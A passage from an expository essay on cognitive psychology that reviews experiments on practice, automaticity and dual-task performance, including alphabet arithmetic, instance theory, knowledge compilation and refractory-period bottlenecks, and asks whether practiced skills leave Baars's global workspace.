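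This is a plausible account of how people catch mistakes, but the evidence that awareness, control and monitoring are lost together is weak. As Baars describes the coding experiment, Langer and Imber measured reported awareness, errors and speed. They could have measured control by asking people to stop partway through a letter or change a step, and monitoring by asking them to point out their own mistakes. Baars instead infers the loss of both from the effect of a title.

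Baars also cites bad habits, accidents and readers who cannot help reading a word as evidence for a loss of control. The psychologist James Reason analyzed catastrophic accidents and found that many may have happened because someone carried out a highly practiced action in the wrong situation. People lose control in such cases, but they have not necessarily lost awareness first, since the reader, for example, is fully conscious of the word.

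Other processes are outside people's control without ever having been conscious. Baars cites Saul Sternberg's 1966 experiment on memory search, in which people seemed to check every item on a remembered list even after they had found a match. They could not stop the search, but the comparisons are so fast that beginners are not aware of them either. Baars also holds that people have no routine access to how they control their muscles. Most do not realize that the muscles that move their fingers are in the forearm, and a first-time piano student is no more aware of operating them than a concert pianist is.

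People can lose control over the details of an action without losing control over the action itself. Baars points out that a skilled typist does not direct each finger movement, but the movements still serve her purpose. He distinguishes these movements from slips of the tongue, which the speaker does not want.

A more serious problem for the link between awareness and monitoring is that people can check a result without knowing how they produced it. Baars and McGovern point out that a listener immediately notices if a friend says "entymology" instead of "etymology", although she is not aware of the processing that lets her understand speech. Similarly, a practiced coder who remembers the code can look at the page and see whether she has turned L into a circle and 3, even if she was not conscious of counting from J. If the Assistants could not judge their own work, they may have forgotten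 how the code worked or not checked.

Baars could reply that checking the page catches a mistake only after it has happened, whereas being conscious of a plan lets a person correct it beforehand. This is a narrower claim, and experimenters could test it by counting how often new and practiced coders stop themselves before writing the wrong symbol. If practiced coders stopped themselves less often, even though they still knew the code and were trying to catch their mistakes, that would support Baars's claim much more directly than the effect of calling them Assistants.

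## Alphabet arithmetic and how steps turn into remembered answers

After working through six sentences in Langer and Imber's letter code, people could list fewer of the steps, but the experiment could not show whether they were still taking those steps. Alphabet arithmetic is a similar task in which each step adds to the response time. A person sees an equation and decides whether it is true. For example, A + 2 = C is true because C comes two letters after A. To check E + 5 = K, a beginner counts F, G, H, I, J, compares J with K, and answers "false".

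### What happens to the counting

Beginners' response times rise in a straight line with the number of letters they have to count. According to Logan's *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (1988), each letter typically adds 400 to 500 milliseconds, on top of about a second for everything else, such as reading the equation and pressing a key. At 450 milliseconds per letter, A + 2 = C should take 1.9 seconds and A + 5 = F should take 3.25.

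Logan gave each participant ten letters to practice, either A to J or K to T. Each letter appeared with 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each pairing had one true equation and one false equation whose answer was off by one letter. Participants answered each of these 80 problems 72 times over 12 sessions. The mapping was consistent, since a given equation was always true or always false.

Average response times ranged from about 4.3 seconds to 0.8 seconds. By the 12th session, the size of the number participants had to add made almost no difference to their times. Anyone still counting would have had to count three extra letters in almost no additional time.

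In a 13th session, people who had practiced A to J worked on K to T, and the others did the reverse. They became much slower, and each letter again added about 400 milliseconds. If 5,760 trials of practice had made them faster at counting in general, they should have counted quickly through the new letters. But they might have become faster only at counting through the letters they had practiced, because checking A + 5 = F gives no practice in getting from P to Q.

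Logan and Klapp (1991), in *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic*, provide better evidence against the idea that practiced people still count, only faster. In one experiment, people learned 40 facts over 12 sessions. In another, people memorized six facts, such as "A + 2 = C", by rote and reached the same degree of automaticity in a single session. The second group had not practiced counting, so they had no practiced count that could have become unconscious.

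Logan and Klapp then gave people 6, 12 or 18 facts. How fast people learned depended on how often each fact appeared, not on how many facts there were. Whether people worked out the answers or tried to remember them also made no important difference.

In Logan's experiment, some participants memorized answers on purpose. Response times for problems that added 5 started to fall more steeply after about 24 presentations, and several people said they had set out to learn these problems because they were the hardest. Many used mnemonics. When Logan tried the task himself, he remembered A + 5 = F as the psychologist A. F. Sanders, and G + 5 = L as Gordon Logan.

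These results make it more plausible that people in Langer and Imber's experiment had memorized the code for common letters. Someone who coded six sentences would have coded E about 37 times, which is more often than Logan's participants had seen each problem with 5 when their times began to drop.

### Turning instructions into rules

In the 1960s the psychologist Paul Fitts divided the learning of a skill into three stages. In the cognitive stage, a learner works out what to do, often by talking herself through it. In the associative stage, she makes fewer errors and begins to combine the parts of the skill. In the autonomous stage, she performs quickly and with little attention. In 1982 John Anderson built on this description and proposed a mechanism for the change, which he called knowledge compilation.

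Anderson distinguished facts, which people can state, from rules, which carry out an action whenever a certain condition holds. A beginner checking whether A + 2 = C knows as facts that she should start at the first letter, move forward one letter at a time until her count matches the number, and compare the letter she reaches with the one given. She also knows that B follows A. At first, general-purpose rules interpret these facts. One rule brings the next instruction to mind, another finds the letter after A, and another updates the count. This is slow, and she has to keep the instructions in mind throughout.

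Proceduralization combines the facts into a specific rule, such as "If the goal is to move on from A, go to B and add one to the count." She no longer has to recall the instruction or which letter follows A, but she still goes through the letters one by one.

Composition merges rules that she uses in succession. The rules that take her from A to B and from B to C become a single rule that skips B: "If the goal is to add 2 to A, go to C." As Logan describes it, composition removes a constant proportion of the steps each time a person carries out the procedure. If it merged neighboring steps in pairs, A + 4 would take four moves, then two, then one. In Anderson's theory, rules also get stronger and run faster each time a person uses them.

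This theory underlies Baars's remark about a procedural format. A person who has compiled a skill uses rules she cannot inspect instead of facts she could state. But according to the theory, she has also stopped performing some of the steps. After proceduralization she no longer recalls the instructions, and after composition she no longer produces the letters in between.

Logan doubted that composition explains alphabet arithmetic. His participants counted by ones until they remembered the answers, without learning to count by twos and then by fours along the way. However, a fully merged rule for A + 2 looks a lot like a memory that A + 2 = C, since both produce the answer in one step and neither helps with K + 2.

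One way to tell whether people are applying a rule or remembering an answer is to reverse the question. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe an experiment by Rabinowitz and Goldberg in which people answered questions such as D + 3 = ?. Those who practiced only a few problems were also quick on the reversed versions of those problems. A rule for getting from D + 3 to G should not help someone who starts with G, but a remembered fact can help in either direction. So people seem to memorize the facts when they see a few problems many times. Anderson and colleagues accept that people remember specific examples and use them to respond faster.

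### A race between counting and memory

Logan's instance theory explains automaticity entirely through memory. It assumes that a person who attends to a problem unavoidably stores a trace of the encounter and retrieves traces of earlier ones. It also assumes that each encounter leaves a separate trace, called an instance. Someone who has worked out that A + 2 = C on 16 occasions has 16 instances that contain the answer.

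When the equation appears again, she starts to count while all the instances race to come to mind, and she answers with whichever finishes first, the count or an instance. Neither counting nor recalling any single instance gets faster. But the more instances there are, the sooner the fastest one tends to come to mind, just as the winning time in a footrace tends to improve when more runners of the same ability enter.

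The mathematics shows how much sooner. Let S(t) be the probability that one instance has not yet come to mind after time t. If the instances are independent, the probability that none of N instances has come to mind is S(t) multiplied by itself N times, or S(t)^N. Logan considers the case in which retrieval times follow a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve that can have the long right tail typical of response times. For this distribution,

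S(t) = exp[−(t/a)^c],

where a sets the time scale and c sets the shape. With N instances, the probability becomes

S(t)^N = exp[−N(t/a)^c] = exp[−(t / (aN^(−1/c)))^c].

This is another Weibull distribution with the same shape, but its scale is aN^(−1/c) instead of a, so the average time of the fastest instance falls in proportion to N^(−1/c).

If c is 2, the average is divided by the square root of N. If a single instance takes 1,000 milliseconds on average, the fastest of 4 instances takes 500 milliseconds, the fastest of 16 takes 250, and the fastest of 64 takes 125. Going from 1 instance to 4 saves 500 milliseconds, while going from 16 to 64 saves only 125. People usually improve with practice in this way, quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

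The race also explains why extra letters stop adding time. At 450 milliseconds per letter, counting takes 900 milliseconds for A + 2 and 2,250 for A + 5. Retrieving a single instance in 1,000 milliseconds would be a little slower than counting two letters but much faster than counting five. With 16 instances, memory is faster for both, and remembering F takes no longer than remembering C. A person has no instances for letters she hasn't practiced, so she has to count.

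If every retrieval time shrinks by the same factor, the spread of the times should shrink by that factor too. No earlier theory had predicted this. Logan fitted curves to the averages and standard deviations of his participants' times. When he forced both to fall at the same rate, the curves fitted about as well as when he let the rates differ. The estimated rates imply that c is between about 3 and 4, so people learned more slowly than in the example above. With c at 3, it takes eight instances to halve the time. Logan also notes that learning would be slower if people failed to store or retrieve some instances.

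Repeated practice could also strengthen a single association between A + 2 and C, so a good fit does not show that the traces are separate. Logan tested this with strings of letters. Some people always judged whether a string was a word. Others alternated between that and judging whether they could pronounce it, and they gained less speed from repetition. But when Logan asked how often each string had appeared, both groups were equally accurate. If the two judgments had weakened each other in a single association, the people who alternated should have been less accurate. Logan admits that people could have both a single association and separate traces, though he sees no need for the association.

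Separate traces could also explain why the commuter cannot remember changing gear. In Logan's theory, she stores her 10,000th gear change just as she stored her 10th. To recall one change, she has to pick it out from thousands of similar ones, which Logan compares to finding a particular tree in a dense forest. When she needs only the right movement, all the traces help her, and the task is more like finding the forest. Practice would then improve her driving while making any one gear change harder to recall, even if she had been conscious of each one.

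### Choosing between counting and memory

Logan and Anderson disagree about whether practice makes a process more efficient or replaces it. *Phases of Learning* (2017), the abstract of a talk on skill learning, notes that such theories have been hard to test because researchers have trouble identifying when people switch from computing an answer to retrieving it.

In *Bending the Power Law*, Rickard (1997) had people report which method they had used. His participants learned an invented operation. To solve 4 # 17, for example, they subtracted 4 from 17 to get 13, added 1 to get 14, and added 17 to get 31. With practice, they could remember 31 instead.

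Rickard agrees with Logan that remembered answers replace calculation, but he rejects the idea that the two methods race. In his theory, people can complete only one retrieval from memory at a time. Counting through the alphabet is a series of retrievals, since they have to remember that B follows A and that C follows B. They therefore cannot finish counting while recalling the answer. When they see A + 2, the first step of counting and the direct memory both become active, and then one suppresses the other. Counting strengthens both methods for that problem, but once people start to rely on memory, only the memory gets stronger.

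Rickard points out that Logan's curves predict times that are too short in the middle of practice and too long at the end, especially for problems with 4 and 5. Logan attributed the discrepancy for 5 to the mnemonics, which he thought also helped people learn the 4s. Rickard's theory predicts this kind of discrepancy whether or not people use mnemonics, because the average times mix two methods.

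Suppose counting always takes 3,000 milliseconds and remembering always takes 1,000. While someone counts on every trial, her times do not vary. When she counts on half the trials and remembers on the other half, her average is 2,000 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 1,000. Once she remembers on every trial, her times stop varying again. The variation therefore rises before it falls, whereas in Logan's theory it should shrink steadily.

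In Rickard's experiments, the averages and standard deviations followed a power curve only when he analyzed calculated and remembered answers separately, not when he combined all the trials. Participants were answering entirely from memory by about the 60th time they saw a problem, and what they learned was highly specific to the problems they had practiced.

Reports alone may not settle what practice does, because a person who was still calculating unconsciously might also say that she had remembered the answer. But the reports divided the trials into two groups with separate, regular learning curves, so they must reflect some real difference in how people reached the answers. The learning was also specific to the practiced problems, as one would expect if people were remembering answers. If they had been doing the same calculation unconsciously, they should have been fast on new problems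 too, at least if the skill was in the calculation and not in the particular numbers.

Logan and Rickard disagree about what happens to the old process, which matters for Baars. If Logan is right, a person may start to count on every trial and stop when a memory arrives. In his simulations, the original method still finished first 16% of the time after 32 encounters, averaged over several assumptions about its speed. Some of the unfinished counting might be too brief for the person to notice, but it would not be producing her answers. Logan also says she may eventually decide to trust her memory and give up counting. In Rickard's theory, memory suppresses counting at the outset, so even this unfinished counting largely disappears.

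### Storing the result of a computation

Haith and Krakauer (2018), in *The multiple effects of practice*, apply a similar idea to movement. They propose that practice works by caching, which means storing the result of a frequent computation for immediate use the next time. Caching would make someone practicing alphabet arithmetic faster, because she skips the computation, and it would free her attention for other things. It would also make her inflexible. If the rules changed so that the answer to A + 2 was no longer C, she might still think of C before she could stop herself.

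Haith and Krakauer distinguish caching from ordinary retrieval, which takes time and can improve with practice. To solve A + 5, someone using Logan's mnemonic first thinks of A. F. Sanders and then gets F from the name. After more practice, she might go straight from A + 5 to F, having cached the result of her memory search.

People can also cache one part of a task and keep computing the rest. Haith and Krakauer use the example of a driver who sees a red light, decides to stop, and presses the brake. If she has cached the link between the light and stopping, she will have trouble when red starts to mean go, but will cope with a car whose pedals are rearranged. If she has instead cached the link between stopping and pressing the brake, she will cope with the new meaning of red but have trouble with the pedals. Du, Krakauer and Haith likewise argue that habits belong to these intermediate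 computations and not to behavior as a whole.

Alphabet arithmetic also has parts, finding the answer and comparing it with the one shown. A person who has stopped counting might remember that E + 5 is J and still have to compare J with the K on the screen. Or she might remember that "E + 5 = K" is false and skip the comparison. Logan's participants could have done either, because they saw the same false equations repeatedly. An experimenter could test which they did by showing them a new false equation, such as E + 5 = M. Someone who remembers J could reject it without counting, but someone who has only learned which equations are false would have to count.

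One step of a skill may therefore be automatic while the next is not. A person who reports that she "just knew" the answer could be right that she didn't count from E to J, but could leave out a comparison that she makes on every trial.

### What is left for Baars to compare

Before practice, a person checking A + 5 = F counts B, C, D, E, F and can report doing so. After practice she reports no counting, and the evidence suggests that she no longer counts. Her response time hardly depends on the size of the number added, she has to count again when the letters are new, and people who memorized the answers by rote perform just as she does. A contrastive analysis of her performance before and after practice would therefore compare counting with remembering, as with the child and her mother adding seven and five.

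The practiced person doesn't know how she retrieves C from memory, but the beginner doesn't know how she retrieves the fact that B follows A, either. Each is aware only of the letter that comes to mind. So if Baars argued that retrieving C is itself an unconscious process, this would not show that practice made it unconscious. Practice has reduced the number of retrievals, and there is no sign that it has made any of them less conscious.

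Logan thought that the evidence for unconscious automatic processes came mainly from people's impressions, since they find it hard to observe what they do automatically. He suggested that people call a response automatic when the answer comes to mind without much thought. In his theory, "thinking" means working through the steps, and a person who retrieves the answer in one step has no intermediate steps to observe. He added that retrieval may also be too quick for the person to observe how it works. That would make retrieval hard to report, but the same is true for the first answer a person ever memorizes.

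Baars's global workspace theory is compatible with much of this, since a specialized process that no longer depends on the others could retrieve the remembered answer. But the results undermine the stronger claim that specialized processes take over the same steps and perform them unconsciously, because in alphabet arithmetic, remembering the answer makes counting unnecessary.

Knowledge compilation more readily allows the steps to continue after practice. A person with the rule "If the goal is to move on from A, go to B" still counts through the letters, although she no longer tells herself to. If learning went no further, her times would still rise with the number of letters, but less steeply, and she might pay little attention to the letters.

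Campbell and Chen's *No Transfer of Training in Simple Addition* describes evidence that counting can improve in this way. In one version of alphabet arithmetic, people became faster at problems they had practiced only as part of longer ones. Practice on B + 3, for example, helped with B + 2 and B + 1. No one can work out B + 2 just by remembering that B + 3 = E, so these people must have learned something about moving through the letters in between. Logan's 13th session could have revealed only a little of this kind of learning. Someone trained on A to J had counted from K to O when checking J + 5, but had not practiced most of the steps through the new letters.

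Some researchers have proposed that adults still count, very quickly, when they do simple sums such as 4 + 3. This would be a much better case for Baars, since most adults would say they just know the answer is 7. In three experiments with 108 people, Campbell and Chen had participants practice sums such as 4 + 3 and then solve 4 + 2 or 4 + 1. The practice did not transfer to the new sums, which suggests that people were not counting. The result is not decisive, because adults have been adding small numbers for decades, and any counting they still do might already be too fast for more practice to improve.

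Logan accepted that people can improve a process as well as memorize its results. In one of his experiments, people judged whether strings of letters were words, and they got somewhat faster even at strings they had never seen. He thought theories such as Anderson's were better suited to tasks in which people learn general procedures.

Memorizing works well in alphabet arithmetic because the same few problems keep coming back. Only parts of driving repeat this way. A commuter who meets the same junction every morning may have memorized when to signal and which gear to use, but the gaps in the traffic are different each time, so she still has to judge each one.

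## Doing two tasks at once after long practice

The commuter can plan a meeting while judging a gap in the traffic, although both seem to need thought. If practice lets her do both at once without doing either more slowly, her driving may no longer need the limited-capacity workspace that Baars identifies with consciousness. Or it may still need the workspace, but too briefly to cause a noticeable delay.

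### Reading stories while taking dictation

Spelke, Hirst and Neisser (1976), in *Skills of divided attention*, trained two students, Diane and John, to read short stories while writing down unrelated words. The students practiced five hours a week for about 17 weeks. An experimenter read out roughly ten words a minute, and the students wrote them down, rarely looking at their writing. After most stories, they answered questions about the plot and characters.

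At first, Diane and John read much more slowly while taking dictation, and their handwriting got worse. By the fourth week, both were close to normal. In the seventh week, the experimenters compared their reading with and without dictation on six days. Diane averaged 331 words a minute with dictation and 329 without. John averaged about 477 with dictation and 491 without, and neither student was consistently slower with it. In a stricter test some weeks later, they remembered as much of the stories they read during dictation as when they only read.

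The experimenters put runs of 20 related words in the dictated lists to find out what the students took in. Diane and John wrote down 20 vehicles in a row without noticing that the words were related. They also failed to notice when successive words formed sentences. When the experimenters showed them the lists afterwards, Diane and John found it hard to believe they had written them. Two other people, who copied a category list and a sentence list without reading at the same time, noticed the patterns at once.

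Even so, Diane and John had been somewhat aware of the words. When the experimenters stopped them after 40 words and tested their memory, Diane recognized 76% of the words and John 70%, though Diane also claimed to recognize a third of the words that had not been dictated. Both noticed rhymes the first time they occurred. They seem to have registered the sound of each word and often identified it, without connecting its meaning to the words before it.

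Once the experimenters told the participants to look for related words, they noticed every rhyming list and almost every category. Their reading suffered at first and then recovered. In the last phase, they wrote "furniture" when they heard "chair" or "table", again while reading at normal speed. More practice had therefore increased what they understood of the dictation, whereas one might expect it to decrease if practice simply pushes a task out of consciousness.

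Even when the two tasks did not interfere with each other, the participants' descriptions of the experience varied. Sometimes they said they thought clearly about each word and repeated it to themselves while writing. At other times, they said they were not even aware of writing.

The students might also have switched quickly between the two tasks. Spelke and colleagues replied that any switching would have to take no measurable time, but their measure was coarse. Diane heard a new word about every six seconds. If she had stopped reading for a tenth of a second for each one, she would have lost less than 2% of her reading time, or about five words a minute. Her speed without dictation varied from day to day between 298 and 355 words a minute, which would have hidden such a small loss.

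### Why a second response has to wait

To detect delays of a tenth of a second, psychologists use much simpler tasks and control exactly when each one starts. For example, a person hears a tone and says whether it is high or low. A circle then appears, and she presses a key to show where it is. If the circle appears a second after the tone, she presses the key about as fast as if there had been no tone. If it appears a twentieth of a second after the tone, she can be several tenths of a second slower. Psychologists call this slowing the psychological refractory period.

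The bottleneck model, which Alan Welford proposed in 1952 and Pashler later developed, divides each task into three stages: a person identifies the stimulus (A, the perceptual stage), chooses a response (B, the central stage), and carries it out (C, the motor stage). She can identify one stimulus while choosing or carrying out a response to another. But she can choose only one response at a time, so the central stage is a bottleneck.

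Suppose a clock starts when the tone sounds. The tone task has finished with the central stage at A1 + B1. The circle appears after a delay called the stimulus onset asynchrony, or SOA, and the person has identified it at SOA + A2. She can start choosing a key only when both have happened, so she starts at the later of the two times. She then needs B2 + C2 to choose and press the key. Her response time counts from the appearance of the circle, so the SOA has to come off the total:

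RT2 = max(A1 + B1 − SOA, A2) + B2 + C2

Suppose perception and movement take 100 milliseconds each in both tasks, and choosing a response takes 300. If the circle appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the person identifies it at 150 milliseconds but is still choosing her answer to the tone until 400. She therefore waits 250 milliseconds before she can start choosing her response to the circle, and RT2 is 100 + 250 + 300 + 100 = 750 milliseconds. If the circle appears much later, there is no wait, and RT2 is 100 + 300 + 100 = 500 milliseconds.

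Now suppose practice cuts the central stage to 50 milliseconds in both tasks. With the same short delay, the tone task finishes its central stage at 150 milliseconds, just as the circle task is ready to start its own. RT2 is 100 + 50 + 100 = 250 milliseconds, the same as at long delays. She still cannot choose two responses at once, but the second choice is no longer delayed.

| Central stage in each task | RT2, stimuli together | RT2, 50 ms apart | RT2, far apart |
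|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 800 ms | 750 ms | 500 ms |
| 150 ms | 500 ms | 450 ms | 350 ms |
| 50 ms | 300 ms | 250 ms | 250 ms |

On this model, practice speeds up the second task both by shortening B2 and by shortening B1, which reduces the wait. When each task's central stage shrinks from 300 to 150 milliseconds, RT2 falls by 150 milliseconds at long delays but by 300 at a delay of 50. The slowdown from doing two tasks at once can therefore shrink greatly without any change in how the mind handles them.

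The formula also lets experimenters work out which stage has to wait. If they make the circle faint, so that identifying it takes 200 milliseconds instead of 100, RT2 should rise by 100 milliseconds at long delays. At the 50-millisecond delay, with a central stage of 300 milliseconds, RT2 should not rise, because the person does the extra perceptual work during time she would have spent waiting. Making the choice of key harder should add the same amount to RT2 at every delay.

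In *Dual-task Interference When a Response is Not Required*, Van Selst and Johnston found interference in two experiments even when the first task called for no response. This suggests that the second response isn't slow only because people have trouble making two movements in quick succession. They concluded that the bottleneck lies in central processing, before the person starts to move.

### Practice until the cost nearly disappears

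In 1992 Pashler wrote that even thousands of trials of practice do not generally eliminate the interference between two tasks. Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, suspected that the usual instructions, which tell people to give one task priority, were partly responsible. They told their participants to treat both tasks as equally important and paid them for speed on both. Participants said "one", "two" or "three" to a low, medium or high tone, and pressed one of three keys to show the position of a circle. On trials with both tasks, the tone and circle were presented at the same time.

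In the first session with both tasks, people took 725 milliseconds to answer the tone when they also had to respond to the circle, and 604 when they did only the tone task. Three sessions later, after each person had done about 2,000 trials of each task, the times were 456 and 445, a difference of 11 milliseconds. For the circle, the difference fell from 46 milliseconds to 4. Neither remaining difference was statistically significant, although the averages came from only seven people.

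The same people then did the tasks under the usual refractory-period instructions. The circle came 50 to 1,000 milliseconds after the tone, and they had to answer the tone first. The interference returned. People responded to the circle much more slowly at the shortest delay than at the longest, and their error rate was 12% compared with 2.6%. Schumacher and colleagues argued that people can run two practiced tasks in parallel but postpone one of them when they have a reason to.

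This second experiment is weaker evidence about the bottleneck than it may seem, because the instruction to answer the tone first would have delayed the key press whether or not there was a bottleneck. After practice, people responded to a circle in about 280 milliseconds and to a tone in about 450. If the circle came 50 milliseconds after the tone, they would have been ready to press the key 330 milliseconds after the tone started. They would then have had to wait at least another 120 milliseconds to let their spoken answer come first.

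In a third experiment, 11 new people learned a harder version of the circle task, in which the order of the positions did not match the order of the fingers. After six sessions, five people had almost no interference, two had a moderate amount and four still had a great deal. The group with the most interference averaged 693 milliseconds when they did both tasks and 522 when a single task came up in the same block of trials. The group with the least averaged 451 and 437.

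Schumacher and colleagues propose that some people schedule their tasks cautiously, finishing one before starting the next, while others let them overlap. But people who were slower on a single task also tended to have more interference, with a correlation of 0.81. The bottleneck model predicts this too, because someone who still needs a long time to choose each response occupies the central stage for longer and delays the other task.

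Another weakness of the original experiment was that people responded to the circle much sooner than to the tone, so they may have finished choosing a key before they had identified the tone. Hazeltine, Teague and Ivry (2002) tried to remove this gap in *Simultaneous dual-task performance reveals parallel response selection after practice*. Seven of their nine participants learned to do the two tasks as well together as separately, and went on to three further experiments. In one, the circle was harder to tell apart from other circles, so that the two tasks took about equally long. The other two used awkward pairings of positions and fingers, and in the last, one stimulus could also come 50 milliseconds before the other.

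With the harder circles, doing both tasks still slowed responses only slightly, by 19 milliseconds for the tone and 1 millisecond for the circle. According to *Dual-task Inference*, the University of Iowa's summary of Hazeltine's research, changing the interval between the stimuli after practice changed the time between the two responses but not the response times. If one task had to wait for the other, moving the stimuli closer together should have slowed at least one response. Hazeltine and colleagues concluded that the practiced tasks did not share a bottleneck.

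They also tested whether people had learned the two tasks as one. Three tones and three positions make nine combinations, and a person could memorize a joint response to each, such as "for a low tone and a circle on the left, say 'one' and press the left key". They would then recall one response instead of making two choices, much as people doing alphabet arithmetic come to recall an answer instead of counting. But participants had practiced only six of the combinations, and they did just as well on the other three. They had apparently learned two separate skills that they could use together.

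Practice does not have this effect on every pair of tasks. In one experiment, people answered the tones with a foot pedal instead of their voice and pressed keys for the visual task. Even after 12 sessions, they still performed much worse when doing both tasks at once, and nobody did so without some loss.

### Looking for a hidden bottleneck

In the worked example, a 50-millisecond bottleneck caused no delay when the stimuli were 50 milliseconds apart. With simultaneous stimuli and fixed processing times, the second task would still have to wait 50 milliseconds, but Hazeltine and colleagues found much smaller delays. Anderson, Taatgen and Byrne (2005) argued in *Learning to Achieve Perfect Timesharing* that there could still be a bottleneck, because processing times vary from trial to trial.

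John Anderson, who proposed knowledge compilation, and his colleagues use a computer model in which a person can apply only one rule at a time, and each rule takes 50 milliseconds on average. A beginner applies 13 rules for each task to recall the instruction, look up which finger goes with the position, press the key, check whether she was right, and so on. That makes about 650 milliseconds of central work per task, which can't overlap with the central work of the other task. Practice merges these rules until a single one remains, such as "If the circle is on the left, press the index finger."

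In the easy version of the tasks, the two remaining rules are rarely needed at the same time. The model assumes that identifying the circle's position takes 50 milliseconds and identifying the tone takes 130. The person has therefore chosen a finger by 100 milliseconds, before she needs to choose a word.

For the harder circles, Anderson and colleagues assumed the worst case, that both stimuli take 130 milliseconds to identify on average. They let each time vary independently and evenly between 65 and 195. The tone task then has to wait only if the person identifies the tone within the 50 milliseconds after she identifies the circle. This happens on about 31% of trials. The average wait on those trials is about 27 milliseconds, because she is usually partway through choosing a finger already. The average over all trials is

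0.31 × 27 ≈ 8.4 milliseconds.

The circle task waits for the tone task just as often, so each should be 8.4 milliseconds slower on average. The tone task actually slowed by 19 milliseconds and the circle task by 1, an average of 10. Anderson and colleagues were right that averages this small cannot rule out a brief bottleneck. But their model predicts that both tasks will slow down a little, and nearly all of the slowing was in the tone task. They acknowledged this problem and said they doubted that the model was correct in every detail.

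Hazeltine and colleagues had estimated from a simulation that any bottleneck would most plausibly last 20 to 30 milliseconds. So the two sides disagreed more about whether to call the remaining effect a bottleneck than about its size. A choice that once took several hundred milliseconds of exclusive processing took at most about 50 after practice.

Tombu and Jolicoeur (2004), in *Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing*, disputed that the costs had vanished, arguing that features of the earlier experiments could have obscured interference. They ran two experiments designed to reduce these confounds and found statistically significant interference when people did both tasks together. They attributed it to a structural limit on central capacity. Such a limit need not mean that tasks take turns, because two tasks could share the capacity and both run a little slower.

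Ruthruff, Hazeltine and Remington (2006), in *What causes residual dual-task interference after practice?*, gave a refractory-period test to people who had already practiced two tasks together. In all four experiments, some interference remained, but they found no evidence of a bottleneck, even when the pairing of senses and responses was less natural. They concluded that practice can eliminate the bottleneck, but that the tasks may still interfere in other ways, for example because the information each one uses centrally competes with the other's.

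These findings are compatible if practice can leave people in different states. The length of the central stage depends on the tasks, the instructions and how quickly a person learns, and people may also differ in whether they take turns between the tasks at all. Switching between tasks can also take time. Maquestiaux, Hartley and Bertsch (2004) found that seven blocks of practice increased the difference in interference between younger and older adults, and proposed that older adults lose a lot of time when they switch. The formula would then need a switching time added to A1 + B1. If switching took 100 milliseconds, the practiced person in the example would need 350 milliseconds at the short delay instead of 250, even though each choice still took 50.

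Measurements of brain activity can help because they do not depend only on the final response. *Localizing practice effects in dual-task performance* describes a study that used an electrical signal over the brain's motor areas to mark when people had finished choosing a response. After five practice sessions, people were faster on both tasks, and the tasks interfered less with each other. The simplest explanation was that the central stage had become shorter, without assuming that people had started to choose two responses in parallel.

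In 2009 Paul Dux and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using functional MRI, which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They followed activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while people trained on two tasks. They found that with practice the region processed the tasks faster, so that people could deal with them in quick succession. If practice had moved the tasks elsewhere in the brain, the region would no longer have been involved, and if practice had given each task its own group of cells there, the patterns of activity for the two tasks would have grown more distinct. Because MRI signals unfold over several seconds, the results are good evidence that the region was still involved, but weaker evidence that it processed the tasks strictly one after the other.

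The question is still open. In a study reported by the trade magazine Carrier Management (2026), the psychologist Torsten Schubert and colleagues had people practice two simultaneous tasks for up to 12 days. The participants became faster and made no errors, but the researchers concluded that the underlying processes still did not run completely in parallel. Schubert says this contradicts the idea that the brain can multitask without limit. Schumacher and colleagues tested a weaker idea, that some people could combine two particular tasks with almost no loss.

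### Has a practiced task left the workspace?

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped turn Baars's global workspace into a theory about brain circuits. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary on research into a language model, they count the refractory period as a sign that the human workspace has limited capacity. On their theory, while one representation occupies the workspace, a person may not notice something else at all, or may perceive it hundreds of milliseconds late.

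If time in the central stage is time in the workspace, a practiced task could avoid interference in two ways. The choice of a key might bypass the workspace, as Baars's claim about practice suggests, or it might still pass through the workspace but take 50 milliseconds instead of 300. Anderson and colleagues found that response times alone can hardly distinguish these possibilities.

The results of Dux and colleagues and the electrical measurements favor a faster passage, at least for the people and tasks studied. If so, the practiced person might have conscious access to her choice of key each time, but for only a twentieth of a second. She might be unable to report such a brief event afterwards, which is the "zero point" problem again. She would also have less to report, because practice has eliminated most of the 13 rules in Anderson's model.

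Dehaene and Naccache's own account of timing makes the faster passage harder to defend. They say that when a person becomes conscious of a stimulus, brain activity suddenly grows and spreads about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus appears, and then sustains itself. By their last experiment, Hazeltine and colleagues' participants were pressing the key about 250 milliseconds after the circle appeared when positions and fingers were paired naturally. Moving the finger takes perhaps 100 milliseconds, so they must have chosen the key at around 150. If 250 milliseconds is even roughly right for a bright circle that people are expecting, they chose the key before they were conscious of the circle.

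This would mean that the practiced choice does not depend on the workspace, although the circle could still enter it a moment later. A participant might see the circle clearly and feel that she pressed the key because she saw it. Baars's theory allows for this, because the circle's position changes unpredictably from trial to trial but the finger assigned to each position stays the same.

A third possibility is that the central bottleneck and the workspace are different things. Van Selst and Johnston's experiments place the bottleneck between perception and movement, but they do not show that the processing there is conscious. Choosing between two responses could require a mechanism that handles one choice at a time without the person being aware of it, just as Shiffrin and Schneider thought that people compare letters one at a time too quickly to notice. In that case, we could not infer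 anything about experience from a shorter or missing bottleneck.

Experimenters could test these possibilities by flashing a faint word at various moments while people do a practiced task, and asking whether they saw it. If the task occupies the workspace, people should miss the word more often during the central stage. With practice, the period when they miss it more often should get shorter if the task passes through the workspace faster, and disappear if the task no longer uses the workspace. If practice shortened the refractory period but people still missed the word for just as long, the bottleneck and the workspace would probably be separate. The experimenters would have to keep the word from interfering with how well people see the circle, for example by presenting the practiced task entirely in sound. Even then, the test would measure access to the word, not the experience of the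 practiced task.

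## Color naming, word reading and whether a skill can be switched off

Diane and John were trying to read and take dictation at the same time, so practice helped them do what they wanted. But someone who sees a billboard reads the word on it without deciding to. To find out whether a practiced skill operates even when a person doesn't want it to, psychologists use tasks in which the skill makes people do worse. The best known is the Stroop task, in which a person sees the word GREEN in red ink and has to say "red". She takes longer than she would to name the color of a red patch, and sometimes she says "green" by mistake.

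### Why words interfere with colors

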